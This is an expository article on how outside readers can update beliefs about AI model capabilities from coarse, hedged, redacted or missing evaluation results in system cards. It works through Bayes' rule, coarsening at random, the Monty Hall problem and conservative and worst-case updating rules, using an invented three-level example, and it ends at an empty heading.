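# Updating beliefs about AI capabilities from coarse or incomplete evaluation results

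## Coarse and incomplete evaluation results

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. An evaluator gives the model tasks, such as exam questions, programming jobs or a simulated network to break into, scores its attempts, and draws a conclusion about its ability in that field. Developers run most of these tests themselves and publish the results in a system card, a long document that accompanies a new model. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), developers typically use evaluations to determine whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which the developer's own framework requires stronger safeguards. Depending on the answer, they may add technical protections, restrict access, delay the release or investigate further.

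Outsiders depend heavily on AI companies, which have been the main source of details about the technology and its risks, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. There are also independent evaluators, including METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR states on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access to models and free usage.

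A test score depends on both a model's capability and elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and effort that evaluators use to bring out what the model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an older but clear example. On a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws of one type. Another team then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

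Capability also differs from risk, which concerns how probable harm is and how bad it would be. Risk depends on what a model can do, who can use it, what its users want and what safeguards surround it, so an estimate of capability can be high while an estimate of risk is low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models under review was low, yet thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ziosi and colleagues add that developers have little guidance on how to incorporate evaluation results into a wider model of risk. Most of the updating rules below apply to capability first, and a conclusion about risk needs further premises.

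### Five kinds of partial result

Published results are often thinner than the tests behind them. They fall short of a full set of scores in five ways:

- A band places the model between two thresholds. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which relate to making known chemical or biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which relate to novel ones.
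- A bound limits the value on one side only. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours".
- A hedge declines to exclude a level without asserting it. OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level of cyber capability for its model Astra, as Reuters reported in August 2026.
- A gap is a missing piece: a benchmark that the developer did not report, or a redacted passage. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).
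- A disputed score is a number that changes with the way evaluators count or model the runs. METR itself called its June 2026 time-horizon figures, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, not robust.

Bands, bounds and hedges are coarse results because they only narrow the true value to a set of possible values. A result is incomplete when some tests, runs or findings are missing, withheld or unusable. A disputed score leaves the reader with an incomplete result if they discard the contested runs, or a coarse one if they keep every rival figure.

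How much information a coarse result loses depends on where the true value lies within the reported range. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case in which outsiders later learned more about the underlying estimate. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording fits 1.2 as well as it fits 1.97, so a reader who assumed a value midway between them would have guessed well below both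 Anthropic's and METR's estimates.

A bound often reflects the limits of the test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines METR's time horizon as the time humans typically take over tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If a suite contains few tasks long enough to defeat the model, evaluators cannot find the length at which its success rate falls to 50%, so they can defend only a lower bound. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has since added tasks far longer than those in its original suite. The bound of "at least 16 hours" therefore applies to the older suite and is not a ceiling on what anyone can measure now. The longer tasks do not seem to have solved the problem, since the full title of METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and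 colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

Scores can change even when no one disputes the result of any run. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed METR's time horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Treating equal multiples of a time horizon as equal progress depends on this assumption. Fithian allowed the line to curve and found it nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. If so, it is much easier for a model to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

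The simplest error with gaps in results is to fill one in without noticing. METR (2026), reviewing the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing response as negative. METR also listed the survey's sample size among its weaknesses, and in a small sample a single answer can matter. A missing response is different evidence from a negative one, and readers can't separate the two once a summary has merged them.

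### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

The standard account of how to revise a belief is Bayes' rule. It starts from a prior, the probability that someone gives to a claim before seeing a piece of evidence, and yields a posterior, the probability after taking the evidence into account. The rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4: one part for the claim, four parts against. In that form the rule is a multiplication:

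posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. In a capability evaluation, the evidence is the result and the claim is that the model has the capability.

Suppose an evaluator gives a 20% prior probability to the claim that a new model can carry out a certain kind of network intrusion without help. She runs a test that models with the capability pass 90% of the time and models without it pass 15% of the time, perhaps because a similar problem appeared in their training data. The new model passes. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.15 = 6, so her odds of 1 to 4 become 6 to 4, a posterior of 60%. A colleague who started at 2%, or odds of 1 to 49, arrives at 6 to 49, about 11%. Both multiplied their odds by six, but they still disagree because they started with different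 priors.

In its review of the February report, METR agreed with Anthropic that there was very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. But METR judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish this, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence from outside the report, including its own evaluations of the model. The posterior can therefore be low even when the likelihood ratio for the document reporting it is weak, and readers who already held the conclusion on other grounds should not count the document as much further confirmation.

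Evidence with a likelihood ratio near 1 barely changes the odds, however impressive it looks. If a developer would have published the same sentence whether or not its model had the capability, a reader learns nothing about the capability from it. This principle is hard to apply in practice because the reader has to know something about how the sentence came to be published.

### "It is true" and "I was told it"

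An evaluator inside a company can see the scores and logs, but an outside reader has only a report about them. The evidence in the reader's likelihood ratio therefore has to be the arrival of that report. In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern ask whether observing a statement is the same as discovering that it is true. Often it isn't, because the fact that someone made this statement rather than another can itself carry information.

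They illustrate this with an old puzzle. Of three prisoners, a, b and c, two will die, and each is equally likely to be the survivor. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer truthfully names c. The obvious calculation is to delete the case in which c survives and rescale the rest, which raises a's chance of survival from 1/3 to 1/2. But if a knows that the jailer never names c when he can avoid it, a's chance is zero. The jailer would have named b if a were the survivor, so b must be the survivor. The jailer's statement has the same content in both versions, and only the difference in his habit changes a's chance from 1/2 to zero.

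This can happen even when no one is hiding anything. *Robust Probability Updating* (van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with a fair die. Someone rolls it and truthfully announces either "1 to 4" or "3 to 6". If the roll is 1 or 2, they must announce "1 to 4", and if it is 5 or 6, they must announce "3 to 6". If it is 3 or 4, both announcements would be true, so they pick one at random with equal probability. You hear "1 to 4". How probable is it that the roll was a 3?

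After the speaker announces "1 to 4", the probability that the roll was a 3 is 1/6. In 6,000 rolls, each number comes up about 1,000 times. All of the 1s and 2s lead to "1 to 4", but only about half of the 3s and 4s do. The speaker announces "1 to 4" about 3,000 times, and about 500 of those rolls are 3s. Answering 1/4, because 3 is one of the four numbers still possible, wrongly assumes that each of the four is equally likely to lead to the announcement. A 3 leads to it only half as often as a 1 does.

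Van Ommen and colleagues use the term "naive conditioning" for deleting the states that a report excludes and rescaling the probabilities of the rest, without considering how the report came about. They accept Bayes' rule itself. The mistake is applying it to the rolls alone instead of to every pair of a roll and an announcement that might follow it.

Naive conditioning leaves out the reporting mechanism, the probabilistic process that turns the true state of a model into the report a reader sees. (The technical literature also calls this the "coarsening mechanism" or "protocol".) For an AI model, the mechanism includes the choice of tests, the effort evaluators spent on elicitation, where the developer set its threshold, the decision about which scores to publish, the wording, and any redactions. Some of these reflect self-interest, and van Ommen and colleagues mention that a company may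 want to present its performance in the best light. Others are closer to accidental, such as a test suite running out of long tasks.

Outsiders can usually see only part of this. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on another Anthropic system card, agreed with the company's decision that its new model had not reached the CB-2 threshold, but asked what kind of higher number would have triggered it. Without an answer, a reader knows which side of the threshold Anthropic put the model on, but not where the threshold is. That makes it hard to estimate how probable the same verdict would have been for a somewhat stronger model, and the likelihood ratio depends on that probability.

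### A model with three levels

We can use a small invented example to compare updating rules on the same numbers. A new model has a Low, Moderate or High level of some dangerous capability, and the developer's threshold is at High. Before any report appears, a reader gives the three levels probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

The developer evaluates the model and publishes one of two statements. "Threshold not reached" means the level is Low or Moderate. "Threshold cannot be ruled out" means it is Moderate or High. The developer is truthful, meaning the true level is always one of the two that the statement allows.

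| True level | Prior probability | Statements the developer can truthfully make |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | "threshold not reached" |
| Moderate | 0.3 | either statement |
| High | 0.2 | "threshold cannot be ruled out" |

A Low model always produces the first statement in the table, and a High model always produces the hedge. A Moderate model can produce either, like a 3 or a 4 on the die. A cautious developer might use the hedge for nearly every Moderate model, while a developer keen to avoid the cost of stronger safeguards might hardly ever use it. The probability that a Moderate model receives the hedge is *q*. It need not reflect a deliberate choice, since noisy test results could also determine which statement a Moderate model receives.

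The reader now opens the system card and finds "threshold cannot be ruled out". This eliminates Low, but the priors and the developer's honesty are not enough to determine what probability the reader should give to High, because neither fixes *q*.

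## Updating when the reporting mechanism is known

Suppose the reader learns *q*, perhaps because a former employee explains how the developer words its reports. Bayes' rule then gives a single answer, which we can compare with the one from naive conditioning. The Monty Hall problem has the same structure with smaller numbers.

In the Monty Hall problem, a car stands behind one of three doors and goats stand behind the other two. You pick door 1. The host knows where the car is and always opens another door with a goat behind it. He opens door 3 and offers to let you switch to door 2. Naive conditioning rules out door 3 and gives the other two a probability of 1/2 each, so switching would make no difference.

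Gill (2010), in *The Monty Hall Problem is not a Probability Puzzle*, solves the problem using odds. The player picks door 1, and the initial odds on the three doors are 1:1:1. The host must open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, and can't open it if the car is behind door 3. If the car is behind door 1, he has a choice, and Gill writes *q* for the probability that he opens door 3. Once he opens door 3, the odds of door 2 against door 1 are therefore 1 to *q*. If he chooses by tossing a fair coin, *q* is 1/2 and switching wins two times in three. The naive answer of even odds is right only if he always opens door 3 when he can. If he avoids door 3 whenever possible, the car is certainly behind door 2.

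Since *q* can't exceed 1, switching is never the worse choice. A player can therefore decide without knowing *q*, even though she can't put a probability on winning. Gill thinks the puzzle is better read as a decision problem, because the original question was about what to do, not the probability of winning.

In Jaeger's (2005) version of the Monty Hall problem, from *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference*, you privately choose door 1, but before you can announce your choice, the host tosses a coin to decide which of the two goat doors to open. He opens door 3. He would have done so half the time if the car were behind door 1 and half the time if it were behind door 2, so the naive answer of 1/2 is now correct. You see the same open door and the same goat as in the original problem, but in Jaeger's version the host could have opened your door too.

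### Solving the three-level example

Every High model in the invented example receives the hedge, and a Moderate model receives it with probability *q*. With priors of 0.2 for High and 0.3 for Moderate, Bayes' rule gives:

P(High | "cannot be ruled out") = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3*q*)

If *q* = 0.5, then out of 1,000 models, about 200 are High, and all of them get the hedge. About 300 are Moderate, and 150 of them get it. So 200 of the 350 hedged models are High, or 57%. The same reasoning gives the probability that a model is Moderate after the other statement, "threshold not reached".

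| Value of *q* | P(High) after "cannot be ruled out" | P(Moderate) after "not reached" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Naive conditioning | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The hedge is stronger evidence of High capability when the developer is reluctant to use it. If a developer hedges about every Moderate model (*q* = 1), its hedge only doubles the probability of High, from 0.20 to 0.40. A developer that hedges about one Moderate model in ten will mostly be hedging about High ones. The same sentence in two system cards can therefore justify very different conclusions. The naive answer for the hedge is 0.40, which is the lowest probability of High that any value of *q* allows.

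The bottom row of the table also contains a contradiction. Naive conditioning puts Moderate at 0.60 after the hedge and at 0.375 after the other statement, both above the prior of 0.30. A reader who always updated this way would know, before opening the system card, that reading it would make Moderate more probable. If that were reasonable, she should have raised the probability already. Correct posteriors can't all move the same way, because their average, weighted by how often each statement appears, has to equal the prior. At *q* = 0.5, Moderate rises to 0.43 after the hedge and falls to 0.23 after the other statement, and the weighted average is 0.30. Grünwald and Halpern point out the same problem in the case of the prisoner who asked the jailer for a name, where naive conditioning raises the prisoner's estimate of his chances whichever name he hears.

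### Coarsening at random

Naive conditioning is sometimes right, as Jaeger's version of the game show demonstrates, and there is an exact condition for when. Gill and Grünwald (2008), in *An Algorithmic and a Geometric Characterization of Coarsening at Random*, give a short definition. Let *A* be the set of states that a report leaves open, and let π(*A* | *x*) be the probability that the mechanism produces this report when the true state is *x*. Reports are truthful, so *x* always belongs to *A*. The mechanism satisfies coarsening at random, or CAR, if for every report *A* and every two states *x* and *x′* in *A*:

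π(*A* | *x*) = π(*A* | *x′*)

The condition is that a given report is equally probable under every state consistent with it. The statisticians Daniel Heitjan and Donald Rubin identified this condition in 1991 while working on incomplete data.

To see why CAR matters, write out Bayes' rule for a report:

P(*x* | report *A*) = P(*x*) π(*A* | *x*) / Σ P(*x′*) π(*A* | *x′*)

The sum runs over all the states in *A*. If π has the same value for each of them, it cancels, leaving the prior of *x* divided by the total prior of *A*, which is naive conditioning. The converse is also true, by a theorem that Grünwald and Halpern take from earlier statistical work: if naive conditioning gives the right posterior for every state, π must be the same for every state with a positive prior. So CAR holds exactly when readers can ignore how a report came about.

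In the three-level example, no value of *q* satisfies CAR. "Threshold cannot be ruled out" is compatible with either Moderate or High. A High model always receives that statement, so CAR requires that a Moderate model always receive it too, which means *q* = 1. "Threshold not reached" is compatible with either Low or Moderate. A Low model always receives it, so CAR requires the same of a Moderate model, which means *q* = 0. At *q* = 1, naive conditioning is correct for "Threshold cannot be ruled out", but for "Threshold not reached" it gives Moderate a probability of 0.375 when the true figure is zero. When *q* is strictly between 0 and 1, naive conditioning is wrong for both statements.

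None of this depends on the particular priors or on there being three levels. Grünwald and Halpern prove that when a mechanism can produce exactly two reports, and they overlap, CAR fails unless the overlap has a prior probability of 0 or 1. The die in the previous section is another instance, and van Ommen and colleagues note that no way of choosing between its two announcements satisfies CAR. Overall, Grünwald and Halpern conclude that CAR holds rather infrequently. It is even harder to satisfy when evidence shifts probabilities without excluding any state, as in Jeffrey conditioning.

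Jaeger gives a test for CAR that requires listing the reports each state could lead to, but not knowing their probabilities. If one state's list contains everything on another's and something more, CAR is impossible. The example fails this test because Low can lead only to "not reached", while Moderate can lead to "not reached" or the hedge. Under CAR, a report has the same probability in every state that could lead to it, and the probabilities on each state's list must add up to 1. "Not reached" is the only report on Low's list, so it would have probability 1 in both states, leaving no probability for the hedge in Moderate. Failing the test proves that a mechanism violates CAR, but a mechanism can also violate CAR and still pass.

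Jaeger also distinguishes between CAR for a single report and CAR for every report a mechanism can produce. Someone reading one system card that contains the hedge needs CAR to hold only for the hedge. If she has good reason to think that this developer hedges about every Moderate model, her naive answer of 0.40 is correct, even though the same method would have failed on the other statement. Someone writing a rule for reading all system cards needs CAR to hold for every report, but it can't hold for both of these statements.

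### Bands that never overlap

Grünwald and Halpern prove that CAR holds for every possible reporting mechanism if and only if no two possible reports overlap. Each state then has exactly one truthful report, so there is no choice about what to report and no need to know the mechanism.

Suppose that a regulator makes the developer in the example choose between "Low" and "Moderate or High". A reader who sees "Moderate or High" rules out Low, so the probability of High becomes 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.40. Naive conditioning on the hedge left the same levels and gave the same number. But the number is now correct however cautious or self-interested the developer is, because a Moderate model can no longer receive a more flattering label.

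Many measuring instruments report exact values only within a fixed limit. *Handling Missingness and Censoring in Dirichlet Mixture Models* (2026), a statistics paper on proportion data, considers parts of a mixture that are too small for current equipment to measure. Because the equipment's limit is a fixed threshold, the paper treats "too small to measure" as coarsening at random. A capability test has the same form if it reports an exact score up to a fixed maximum and "above the maximum" otherwise.

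So a reader can safely condition on fixed, disjoint bands that the developer always publishes. Every part of that description is necessary:

- If a developer can move a boundary after seeing the score, the possible reports overlap again. A model that scored 45% might appear as "below 50%" or as "below 80%", and the choice between them carries information.
- If a developer can decline to publish, silence becomes an additional report that is compatible with every band.
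- If a band comes with an optional hedge, such as "Moderate, though we cannot exclude High", the hedged version overlaps with the band above it.

Even with perfect bands, the reader can condition only on the quantity the developer sorted into them, which is normally a test score. The reader may be able to take "the score fell between 40% and 60%" at face value but not "the capability is Moderate", because a strong model can score badly after weak elicitation. Inferring capability from the score requires a separate likelihood ratio. Where the band's edges are not public, as with the CB-2 threshold that Mowshowitz asked about, the reader doesn't know which scores to condition on.

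### Choosing the scale before seeing the result

Overlapping reports are not always a problem. Imagine that an outside evaluator has two tests for the same capability. One separates Low from the levels above it, and the other separates High from the levels below it. She picks one at random and publishes the result, whatever it is. The possible reports are "Low", "Moderate or High", "Low or Moderate" and "High". The second and third overlap at Moderate, just as the developer's two statements do.

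CAR still holds here. If the evaluator runs the cheap test with probability 0.7, Moderate and High models are each reported as "Moderate or High" 70% of the time. The naive answer of 0.40 for High is therefore correct, and it would be correct for any other probability of running the cheap test. The difference from the developer's case is that the true level did not affect the choice of scale. In that case, the same evaluation of a Moderate model could lead to either statement, and the choice between them may not have been random.

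Grünwald and Halpern describe this procedure in general form, with a choice among any number of sensors, each of which sorts the possible states into non-overlapping groups. Statisticians call this coarsening completely at random. The procedure isn't the only way to satisfy CAR. Jaeger's host, who opens a goat door before hearing the player's choice, has three possible reports, any two of which overlap, and no combination of fixed scales produces that pattern. Naive conditioning works in his case only because his coin is fair, and it can fail again if the coin favours one side.

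Jaeger takes this fragility as a reason for suspicion. He proposes that a natural reporting process should be robust, meaning that CAR still holds when the probabilities inside the process change slightly, and honest, in the technical sense that producing the report uses no more information about the true state than the report reveals. He proves that a mechanism with either property must be equivalent to picking a scale independently of the true state. He argues that we shouldn't assume the probabilities behind a report happen to balance, since we usually know little about how the report came about.

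Gill and Grünwald dispute part of this. They show how to generate every mechanism that satisfies CAR using only a uniform random choice, and they consider a fair coin natural, with no need for special adjustment. But some of the mechanisms their method produces are extremely complicated, and they agree with Jaeger that in practice CAR will very rarely hold unless the choice of scale is independent of the truth. Their disagreement with him about what counts as robust therefore makes little difference to someone reading a system card.

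It helps such a reader to know whether anyone saw the results before deciding how to report them. An evaluator who commits to a scale in advance passes Jaeger's honesty test. A developer that knows its model is Moderate and then picks between two true sentences fails the test even though it hasn't lied, because its choice depends on knowledge that the chosen sentence leaves out.

### Silence

A developer can also publish nothing. Grünwald and Halpern treat missing data as a report that rules out no state, so silence is another case of coarsening. Naive conditioning on silence changes no probabilities, so a reader who began with a probability of 0.20 for High would stay at 0.20.

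That is correct only if the developer is equally likely to stay silent whatever the level. Suppose instead that it publishes its results 90% of the time when the model is not High, but only 30% of the time when it is. Silence then has a probability of 0.10 for a model that is not High and 0.70 for one that is, so the likelihood ratio is 7. Prior odds of 1 to 4 become 7 to 4:

P(High | silence) = (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.14 / 0.22 ≈ 0.64

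The probability of High has more than tripled even though the developer published no scores. Publication would also be evidence, but against High. A reader who knows that the developer has released its results, but hasn't seen them, should lower the probability of High from 0.20 to about 0.08.

We calculated the 0.64 by assuming that the developer ran the test. Suppose instead that it skips the test 40% of the time for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a staff shortage, and behaves as before the rest of the time. Silence now has a probability of 0.46 if the model is not High and 0.82 if it is. The likelihood ratio falls from 7 to about 1.8, and the probability of High rises only to 0.31. If a developer says which tests it skipped and why, readers can separate gaps unrelated to the model from gaps that may hide a High result. Otherwise, they have to apply the same blended likelihood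 ratio to every gap.

Silence can also be reassuring. A developer might prefer to publish High results because they advertise its model's power or show that it takes dangers seriously. If it published 60% of its High results and 30% of the others, silence would lower the probability of High from 0.20 to 0.125. Whether silence is a bad sign therefore depends on which results the developer prefers to release.

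Medical statisticians have the same difficulty with patients who leave a trial early. Grünwald and Halpern discuss a trial in which researchers measure blood pressure before and after several weeks on a new drug, but have no final reading for patients who drop out. The simplest assumption is that the drug works equally well on the dropouts and on those who stay, which is CAR, also called missing at random. This can be false, and in one real study they mention, physicians judged that the drug affected the dropouts very differently. Data from the remaining patients could not have settled whether it did. Similarly, readers of a system card cannot tell from the reported benchmarks why another one is missing.

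### Where *q* would have to come from

Everything above is arithmetic once *q* or the publication rates are known, but probability theory doesn't provide those numbers, and readers seldom have them. Grünwald and Halpern add that it may not even be clear which reports were possible. Few people have a list of the sentences a system card might contain before they open it, let alone a probability for each. In survey statistics, *Coarsening-adjusted estimators for finite-population indicators* (2026) starts from the same gap and models each answer as the result of both a true value and a hidden variable for the respondent's reporting behaviour. Different combinations of the two can lead to the same answer, so the answer usually narrows down the behaviour without identifying it.

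People often set *q* to 0.5 because its value is unknown. When a reader has only one report to interpret, only her expected value of *q* affects the answer, so she should use 0.5 if her beliefs about *q* are symmetric around one half. For the hedge, this gives 0.57. But symmetry is an assumption about the developer, and a reader who expects companies to avoid costly safeguards doesn't share it. Gill strongly objects to assuming by default that unknown probabilities are uniform, and blames this habit for disasters including the wrongful conviction of the Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk.

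Even a long series of reports can't establish by itself how often a developer hedges about Moderate models. Suppose that a developer has published the hedge for 35% of its models. If the reader is confident that 20% of those models were High and 30% Moderate, she can solve 0.2 + 0.3*q* = 0.35 and get *q* = 0.5. But she needs evidence other than the reports to support those two percentages. The same record fits a developer with 35% High models that never hedges about a Moderate one, and a developer with 5% High and 30% Moderate models that always does. A hedged model is certainly High in the first case but has a 14% probability of being High in the second.

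Readers also cannot tell from the record whether CAR holds. Grünwald and Halpern cite a theorem by Gill, Mark van der Laan and James Robins that any pattern of reports is compatible with CAR, however many reports there are. In the example, a reader who wants to keep CAR could explain the 35% by supposing that 35% of the models are High, 65% are Low and none is Moderate. Grünwald and Halpern reply that this keeps CAR only by giving zero probability to a level the reader had considered possible.

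To estimate *q* directly, someone would need to find models that were Moderate according to evidence independent of the developer's wording, and count how many had received the hedge. If 10 of 20 such models had received it, the estimate of *q* would be roughly 0.5, with a wide margin of error. Outsiders have almost no data for this estimate if the developer has released only a few comparable models and rewritten its thresholds between them.

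## Updating when the reporting mechanism is unknown

Most readers of a system card will never learn *q*, the probability that a developer gives a Moderate model the hedge "threshold cannot be ruled out". They still have to decide how probable High is given the hedge. Researchers have proposed several rules for this. With the same priors as before (0.5 for Low, 0.3 for Moderate and 0.2 for High), the rules give probabilities for High ranging from 0.20 to 1.

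### Reporting the whole range

The most cautious approach is to try every possible value of *q* and keep all the answers. De Cooman and Zaffalon propose this method, called conservative updating, in *Updating Beliefs with Incomplete Observations* for readers who know nothing about the reporting mechanism. For the hedge, the formula 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3*q*) gives 1 when *q* is 0 and 0.40 when *q* is 1. So the reader concludes that the probability of High is between 0.40 and 1, and doesn't treat any value in that range as more likely than another.

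*Updating with incomplete observations*, a shorter paper by de Cooman and Zaffalon (2003), gives a general formula for these limits that covers any number of states and reports. The lowest probability of High comes from counting in its favour only the High models that had to produce this report, and counting against it every non-High model that could have. All the High models (0.2) had to produce it and all the Moderate ones (0.3) could have, so the lower limit is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The highest probability comes from counting in its favour every High model that could have produced the report, and counting against it only the non-High models that could have produced no other. Every Moderate model could have produced another report, so nothing counts against High and the upper limit is 1.

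The lower limit depends on the developer having no alternative to the hedge for High models. If the developer could also publish nothing, it might stay silent about almost every High model, and the range after the hedge would be 0 to 1.

A range of probabilities can still be enough to make a decision. Under de Cooman and Zaffalon's rule, one action is better than another only if it has the higher expected value at every probability in the range. Suppose stronger safeguards cost 10 units, and releasing a High model without them does 30 units of harm. The expected harm without safeguards is then between 12 and 30, so the safeguards are worth using at every probability in the range. If the harm were 20 units, the expected harm would be between 8 and 20, and neither option would be better under the rule. De Cooman and Zaffalon accept this indecision, arguing that anyone who settles on a single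 number in such a case is choosing arbitrarily.

Their own example shows that the rule can leave us with no conclusion at all. A medical test identifies a disease perfectly, and 99% of patients don't have it. One patient's result is missing. Naive conditioning leaves the probability that he is healthy at 0.99. But he is certainly ill if only positive results go missing, and certainly healthy if only negative ones do. Without assumptions about why results go missing, the probability that he is healthy could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who treated every unreported benchmark this way could likewise be unable to draw conclusions about any model's capabilities.

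De Cooman and Zaffalon reply that the only solution is to learn more about how the test produces missing values. A little knowledge can be enough. If positive results are at most ten times as likely to go missing as negative ones, a missing result raises the odds of illness from 1:99 to at most 10:99, so the patient is at least 91% likely to be healthy. Similarly, a reader who is confident that *q* is between 0.2 and 0.8 can narrow the range for High from 0.40–1 to 0.45–0.77. Such knowledge can narrow the original range but never moves the answer outside it.

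### When every report increases uncertainty

Before opening the system card, the reader gives Moderate a probability of exactly 0.30. Conservative updating widens this to a range of 0–0.60 if she finds the hedge, or 0–0.375 if she finds "threshold not reached". These are the only two statements the developer can make, so she knows in advance that reading the card will leave her less certain about Moderate. This effect, known as dilation, is the main objection to interval answers.

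Dilation can also affect what she does. Someone offers her a bet that costs 0.25 and pays 1 if the model is Moderate. Before she reads the card, her expected gain is 0.05, so she should accept. If she reads the hedge, her expected gain ranges from −0.25 to 0.35, and if she reads the other statement, it ranges from −0.25 to 0.125. The rule no longer favours the bet in either case. She therefore seems to have a reason to pay to avoid reading the card, which is strange because the information is free.

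One reply is that the two answers are connected in a way the ranges don't show. If *q* is 0, Moderate has a probability of 0 after the hedge and 0.375 after the other statement. If *q* is 1, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0. For every value of *q*, the average of the two, weighted by how often each statement appears, is 0.30. The range reflects the reader's existing ignorance of *q*, which did not affect her probability for Moderate until she had a particular statement to interpret.

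That explains the width of the range but doesn't justify the bet. To justify it, she has to decide before reading the card. If she commits to buying the bet whatever the card contains, her expected gain is 0.05 for every value of *q*. But she must then stick to the plan after reading a statement, when the range alone no longer supports it.

Dilation also matters less for the question that most readers of a system card care about, which is whether the model needs the safeguards for High models. The probability of High starts at 0.20, rises to between 0.40 and 1 after the hedge, and falls to 0 after the other statement, so these readers learn something from either statement. Only Moderate, the level that both statements allow, becomes less certain either way, so a reader whose plans depend on whether the model is Moderate may learn nothing.

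### Preparing for the worst mechanism

Van Ommen and colleagues also choose a complete plan before any report arrives, but theirs produces a single number. They imagine a game between the reader and the reporting mechanism. The model's true level is drawn from the prior. The mechanism sees the level and picks a truthful statement, and the reader then gives a probability to each level. Her penalty depends on how much probability she gave to the true level. The mechanism tries to maximize her average penalty, and she tries to minimize it, without either knowing the other's strategy.

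Take the logarithmic penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to the true level. It is about 0.36 if she gave the truth 0.7 and 1.20 if she gave it 0.3. The mechanism has a choice only when the model is Moderate. If the reader gave Moderate less probability after one statement than after the other, the mechanism could hurt her by using that statement for every Moderate model. At the solution, she therefore has to give Moderate the same probability after both:

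0.3*q* / (0.2 + 0.3*q*) = 0.3(1 − *q*) / (0.5 + 0.3(1 − *q*))

Solving this gives *q* = 2/7, and putting that value into the formula for the hedge gives High a probability of 0.70. A shortcut avoids solving for *q*. Correct posteriors must average to the prior, so if Moderate has the same probability after both statements, that probability must be the prior, 0.30. The hedge excludes Low, which leaves 0.70 for High. The reader's probability for Moderate never changes, so this rule avoids dilation.

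Van Ommen and colleagues call the condition "reverse CAR". It requires each state to have the same probability after every report that leaves it open, whereas CAR requires each report to have the same probability in every state it leaves open.

With this plan, the reader's expected penalty is 0.61 whatever *q* is. With naive conditioning, it would be 0.57 at *q* = 1 but 0.71 at *q* = 0. Naive conditioning has the lower expected penalty when *q* is above about 0.72, so a reader who is sure that the developer hedges about most Moderate models would do worse with the safer plan. If she ignored the card and kept the prior, her expected penalty would be 1.03.

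Van Ommen and colleagues acknowledge that real companies rarely try to be as uninformative as possible. They use the opponent only to find a plan whose expected penalty has a known upper limit. That limit holds whether the results come from a self-interested developer, a careless one or a noisy test.

In the three-level example, the answer is also 0.70 under the Brier penalty, which uses squared errors, and for a gambler who bets repeatedly and reinvests her winnings, whatever the odds. In other problems, the answer can depend on the penalty. For example, van Ommen and colleagues split one of Monty Hall's doors in two, so that one of the host's reports leaves three possibilities open. After the report that leaves only two, the more probable door gets a probability of 0.67 under the logarithmic penalty and about 0.62 under the Brier penalty.

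One limitation for capability evaluations is that the general theorem behind the 0.70 requires a penalty that treats errors about Low and High symmetrically, and the paper has no result for penalties that are not symmetric enough. Overlooking a High model usually does more damage than raising a false alarm about a Low one, so the guarantee may not hold for a regulator whose penalty reflects that difference.

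The other appears when we change the priors. Suppose High starts at 0.01 instead of 0.20, with Low at 0.69 and Moderate still at 0.30. The hedge still gives High a probability of 0.70, because the calculation depends only on the prior for Moderate. The conservative range is now 0.03 to 1, with a midpoint of 0.52, whereas in the original example 0.70 happens to be the midpoint. Raising High from 1% to 70% keeps the worst-case penalty down, but few people would consider 70% a reasonable belief about a rare capability.

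Van Ommen and colleagues note that one can also read their rule as recommending a prior over mechanisms. If the reader's prior for High is 0.01, the rule amounts to expecting the developer to hedge on one in 70 Moderate models, and if it is 0.20, on two in seven. A reader usually has no reason to think that a developer's wording varies with the reader's priors in this way.

### Averaging over possible mechanisms

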